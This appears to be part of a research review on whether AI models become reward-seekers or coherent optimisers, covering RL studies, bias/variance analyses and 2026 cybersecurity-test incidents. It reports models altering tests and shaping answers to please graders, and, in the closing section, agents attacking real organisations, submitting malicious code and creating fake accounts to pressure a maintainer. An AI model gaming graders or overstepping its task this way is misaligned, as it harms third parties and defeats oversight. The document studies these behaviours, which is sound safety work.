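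Models that had learned to cheat showed the same tendency more strongly. Redwood Research, a safety research group, supplied two models that had learned to alter the tests during training on coding tasks. On short programming problems, one model's behaviour shifted by 86 percentage points depending on which style it believed the grader preferred, compared with 33 before it learned to cheat. The other model's shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the training had apparently taught the models something broader than how to alter them.

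These results undermine the comforting version of Turner's claim, in which a system trained on good work comes to value good work. They don't refute the claim as he defined it, because nobody offered the models a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, and a model might try to please a grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

The evidence for a rising trend comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, which left out the safety training OpenAI gives its released models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The replication was one person's course project, and Højmark and colleagues, who needed many adjustments to get reliable results themselves,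 warn that a negative result may only mean that the documents didn't work. Vigji's result is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Some researchers now study training with a tool from evolutionary biology. The Price equation describes how a trait's average level changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged:

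change in average trait = covariance of trait and reproductive success ÷ average reproductive success

The covariance is positive if individuals with the trait tend to leave more offspring. In training, answers correspond to individuals and reward corresponds to offspring. Suppose 20% of a model's answers begin with a compliment. Those answers earn a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the average is 44%. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.032. Dividing this by the average reward of 0.44 gives about 0.07, so if training copied answers in proportion to their rewards, the share with compliments would rise from 20% to about 27%.

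The compliments might just be more common in answers that earn higher reward for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy scenario in which only an answer's quality earned reward, but a second trait was associated with quality. The trait spread when the association was positive and declined when it was negative. If no answer displayed the trait, it couldn't change. This supports Turner's original reasoning about a robot that never thinks about reward, but also shows why that reasoning is weaker for a model that sometimes does.

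*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same total amount of training, a greater variety of tasks favours strategies that work on all of them, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking outcompetes other strategies if the tasks are varied enough, however rare it is at the start.

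A small example shows why. Suppose that each round of training doubles the strength of any strategy that earns reward, and that reward-seeking starts out 100,000 times weaker than each of the habits suited to particular tasks. After 20 rounds on a single task, reward-seeking is still 100,000 times weaker than the habit for that task, because both have doubled 20 times. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each habit earns reward in only two rounds and becomes 4 times as strong. Reward-seeking earns reward in all 20 and becomes about a million times as strong, which makes it roughly 2.6 times as strong as any of the habits.

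The argument is limited because trying to do what people want also works on every task, so variety favours it over narrow habits too. Which of the two general strategies wins depends on the tasks where they lead to different behaviour. If a grader accepts faked results in 1% of tasks, a reward-seeking model can fake results on those tasks and earn reward that an honest model can't. On tasks with accurate graders, training favours neither strategy. Better grading therefore removes the advantage of reward-seeking, but doesn't by itself remove reward-seeking that a model has already learned.

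### Whether failures come from wrong aims or from noise

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the matter from the other side. An AI might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong thing, or because it is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They distinguish these by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

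error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. For example, two delivery robots might each stop 10 metres from the correct door. The first always stops 10 metres to the left, so its bias² is 100, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. The second stops 10 metres to the left half the time and 10 metres to the right half the time. Its average position is right, so its bias² is 0, its variance is 100 and its incoherence is 1. The robots are equally inaccurate, but only the first looks as if it is aiming at the wrong door.

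Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering science questions, fixing real software and answering multiple-choice questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more incoherent.

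Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent, though the data were noisy. In an artificial test, the researchers trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface, much like Flint's square-root program. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

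Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They point out that very few of the ways a complicated system could behave involve optimising anything. This counting argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments about scheming.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a better model cuts bias² from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2. Total error falls from 10 to 3, so the model is more reliable, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. A finding that larger models are more incoherent on hard tasks therefore doesn't mean that they behave more erratically than smaller ones.

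The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives matched the tasks well. They expect bias to dominate in capable models trained on the wrong objective. The near misses that worry Yudkowsky are such cases, so the study provides little evidence about them.

### How far these findings conflict

Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's answers to different questions fit a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model repeats its mistakes when it attempts the same task again. A person can have consistent political opinions and still make a different mistake each time they assemble a wardrobe. A model's answers could likewise fit a single ranking even if its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

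The honesty experiment with o3 fits both pictures. The late version didn't behave the same way every time, since it kept its promise in 13% of runs even when it believed the grader rewarded breaking it. But changing that belief had an enormous effect on how often it kept its promise. Hägele and colleagues would count a steady shift like this as bias. They also take wrong aims seriously, and say that their results make research on reward hacking and wrongly specified goals relatively more important.

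Researchers disagree about how more powerful systems will behave. Mazeika and colleagues expect goals to become more coherent with scale, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow, whereas Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, difficult tasks to be mostly inconsistent. There are two reasons to think this inconsistency provides less protection than Hägele and colleagues' conclusion implies.

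Developers work hard to remove incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Averaging several attempts reduces variance but doesn't change bias, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with one of the OpenAI models. If bias² is 4 and variance is 6, averaging six independent attempts cuts the variance to 1. Incoherence then falls from 60% to 20%, and most of the remaining error comes from a consistent wrong aim. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them, but it can often check its work before acting, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could.

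A weak but steady tendency can also outweigh strong noise when there are many actions. Suppose each action pushes the world 1 unit in a certain direction, with random variation of about 10 units either way. Nobody watching one action would notice the push. After 10,000 independent actions, the pushes add up to 10,000 units, while the random variation mostly cancels out, leaving about 1,000. Similarly, natural selection produced the eye even though chance determines the fate of most individual animals. Errors within one long task often build on each other instead of cancelling, so this reasoning applies better to thousands of separate agents than to one agent working for a week.

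### Agents that carried tests into the real world

In 2026 several AI models acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations.

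Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident. In each case, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, although most of those transcripts didn't involve such tests.

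The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately connected its test to the internet. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, which leaves one case in the 79 runs with other models. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. No real harm followed.

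Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. In these simulations, it often attacked even though it said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The behaviour was strongest in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

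The incidents are good evidence that current agents can behave as optimisers within a task. The agents found ways round obstacles, and in the worst case they used deception. This is a small instance of the behaviour Omohundro predicted. It didn't require an evil goal, and the agents' knowledge of human values wasn't enough to prevent it.

The agents' actions are poor evidence of long-term goals. The testers had asked for a piece of data, and the goal of getting it explains everything the agents did. Adding a hidden long-term goal would lengthen the explanation without predicting anything more, so Yudkowsky's rule of economy counts against it. If a model had a lasting goal of its own, that goal should affect its behaviour across unrelated tasks, most clearly when pursuing it would make the model fail the task it was given. Neither investigation reported such behaviour. Mythos 5 also stayed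 within bounds in about four out of five runs, so although it was persistent within some runs, its behaviour varied between them.

However, a system doesn't need long-term goals to do serious damage. Grace's point that short-term goals give a system less reason to gather power holds only if the task can be done without it. If people give a more capable agent a task that takes months, money and the cooperation of strangers, the instructions would give it a reason to acquire all three. The danger is that, with the same recklessness, it would give little weight to everything the instructions left out.
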